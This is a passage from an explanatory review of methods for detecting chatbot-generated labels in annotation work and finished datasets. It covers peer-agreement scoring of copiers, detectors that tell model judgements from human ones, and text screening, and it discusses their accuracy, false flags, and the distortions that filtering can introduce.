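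The method's guarantee therefore depends on three conditions. First, given the requester's labels, the answers of two honest workers must be more closely correlated than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest worker. This generally held in tests on real labels when both sides used the same model. Second, workers must cheat in simple ways, by copying or guessing on some items and working honestly on the others. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then adjusts it after seeing the chatbot's answer. Third, human judgement must be the standard, because the score could reward shared human mistakes on questions that models answer better than people.

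To test the score, Zhang's team took real datasets and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, an honest worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 70% for the best older method. On a dataset of hateful comments, the score did barely better than the best older method, at 85% against 84%. The score usually beat its older version even when the requester had a model's labels for only half the items. If the requester doesn't know which chatbot workers use, the team suggests calculating the score with several models and keeping the lowest.

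Older methods do as well or better when few workers copy chatbot answers or when the copiers use many different chatbots, because the copiers then stand out from other workers. Many real projects may meet one of these conditions.

An 85% success rate is also a poor basis for dismissing people. If 5 of 100 annotators copy and the company removes the 10 lowest scorers, at least half of those it removes are honest. The most troubling case, in the last row of the table, is a careful annotator whose tastes differ from everyone else's. This person gets the same score as a copier, although a developer who wants to record disagreement may need their labels most. The score is better suited to choosing whose work to examine more closely.

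### Looking for AI labels in finished datasets

A developer who buys or inherits a dataset can't watch the annotators work and may have only the labels. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to tell human judgements from model judgements using only the scores and the texts being scored. The detector exploits known habits of model judges, such as favouring long, complex or confident answers. To train it, the team had a range of models judge items that people had already judged.

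It worked almost perfectly on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each chatbot answer gets several scores for different qualities. With groups of four judgements from the same source, the best version reached an F1 of 99.8 out of 100. On HelpSteer3, which records a single preference between two answers, the best result was 74.0, when guessing would give about 50. F1 on HelpSteer3 rose from 63.9 with one judgement per annotator to 85.0 with sixteen. Merging the dataset's preference scale into three options, so that it showed only which answer won, not by how much, cut F1 from 72.9 to 57.7. The usual preference label, a plain choice between two answers, contains even less information.

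Two further results make the detector less useful against secret chatbot use. Mixing judgements from several models lowered F1 on HelpSteer2 from 99.8 to as low as 66.9, and annotators who hide their chatbot use are unlikely to all use the same chatbot. Models that people rate more highly were also harder to detect, so the problem will probably grow as chatbots improve. Developers can at least record which annotator produced each label, because nobody can group the judgements by annotator without that record.

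Datasets of written answers offer more evidence, but screening can wrongly flag human writing. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of text by its variety of words, its use of rare phrases and how much several small models differ in the probability they assign it. It then compares the result with text known to predate chatbots. The first version's threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean collections, those without AI text, but it flagged 21% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample lowered the rate to about 4%. Most of the "human" text in this test came from templates, so the rates could differ for real contracts or medical notes.

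The team also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model. They hid eight invented facts in a small collection of mostly repetitive or generated text, then trained a model on what was left after removing increasing amounts of it. The model learned nearly all the facts even with nothing removed, so there was no damage to repair. When the team removed three-quarters of the collection, they also lost two or three of the texts that stated the facts, and the model's recall fell. The experiment was tiny, but any filter for suspicious text can also remove useful text.

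Carelessly filtering chatbot labels out of preference data can distort it more than leaving them in. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and 100 of 1,000 labels come from a chatbot that always picks A. The dataset then shows 64% for A. Suppose a filter removes all 100 chatbot labels, but also removes a fifth of the human labels for A because they resemble the chatbot's. That leaves 432 labels for A and 360 for B, or 54.5% for A, which is further from the true 60% than the unfiltered 64% was.
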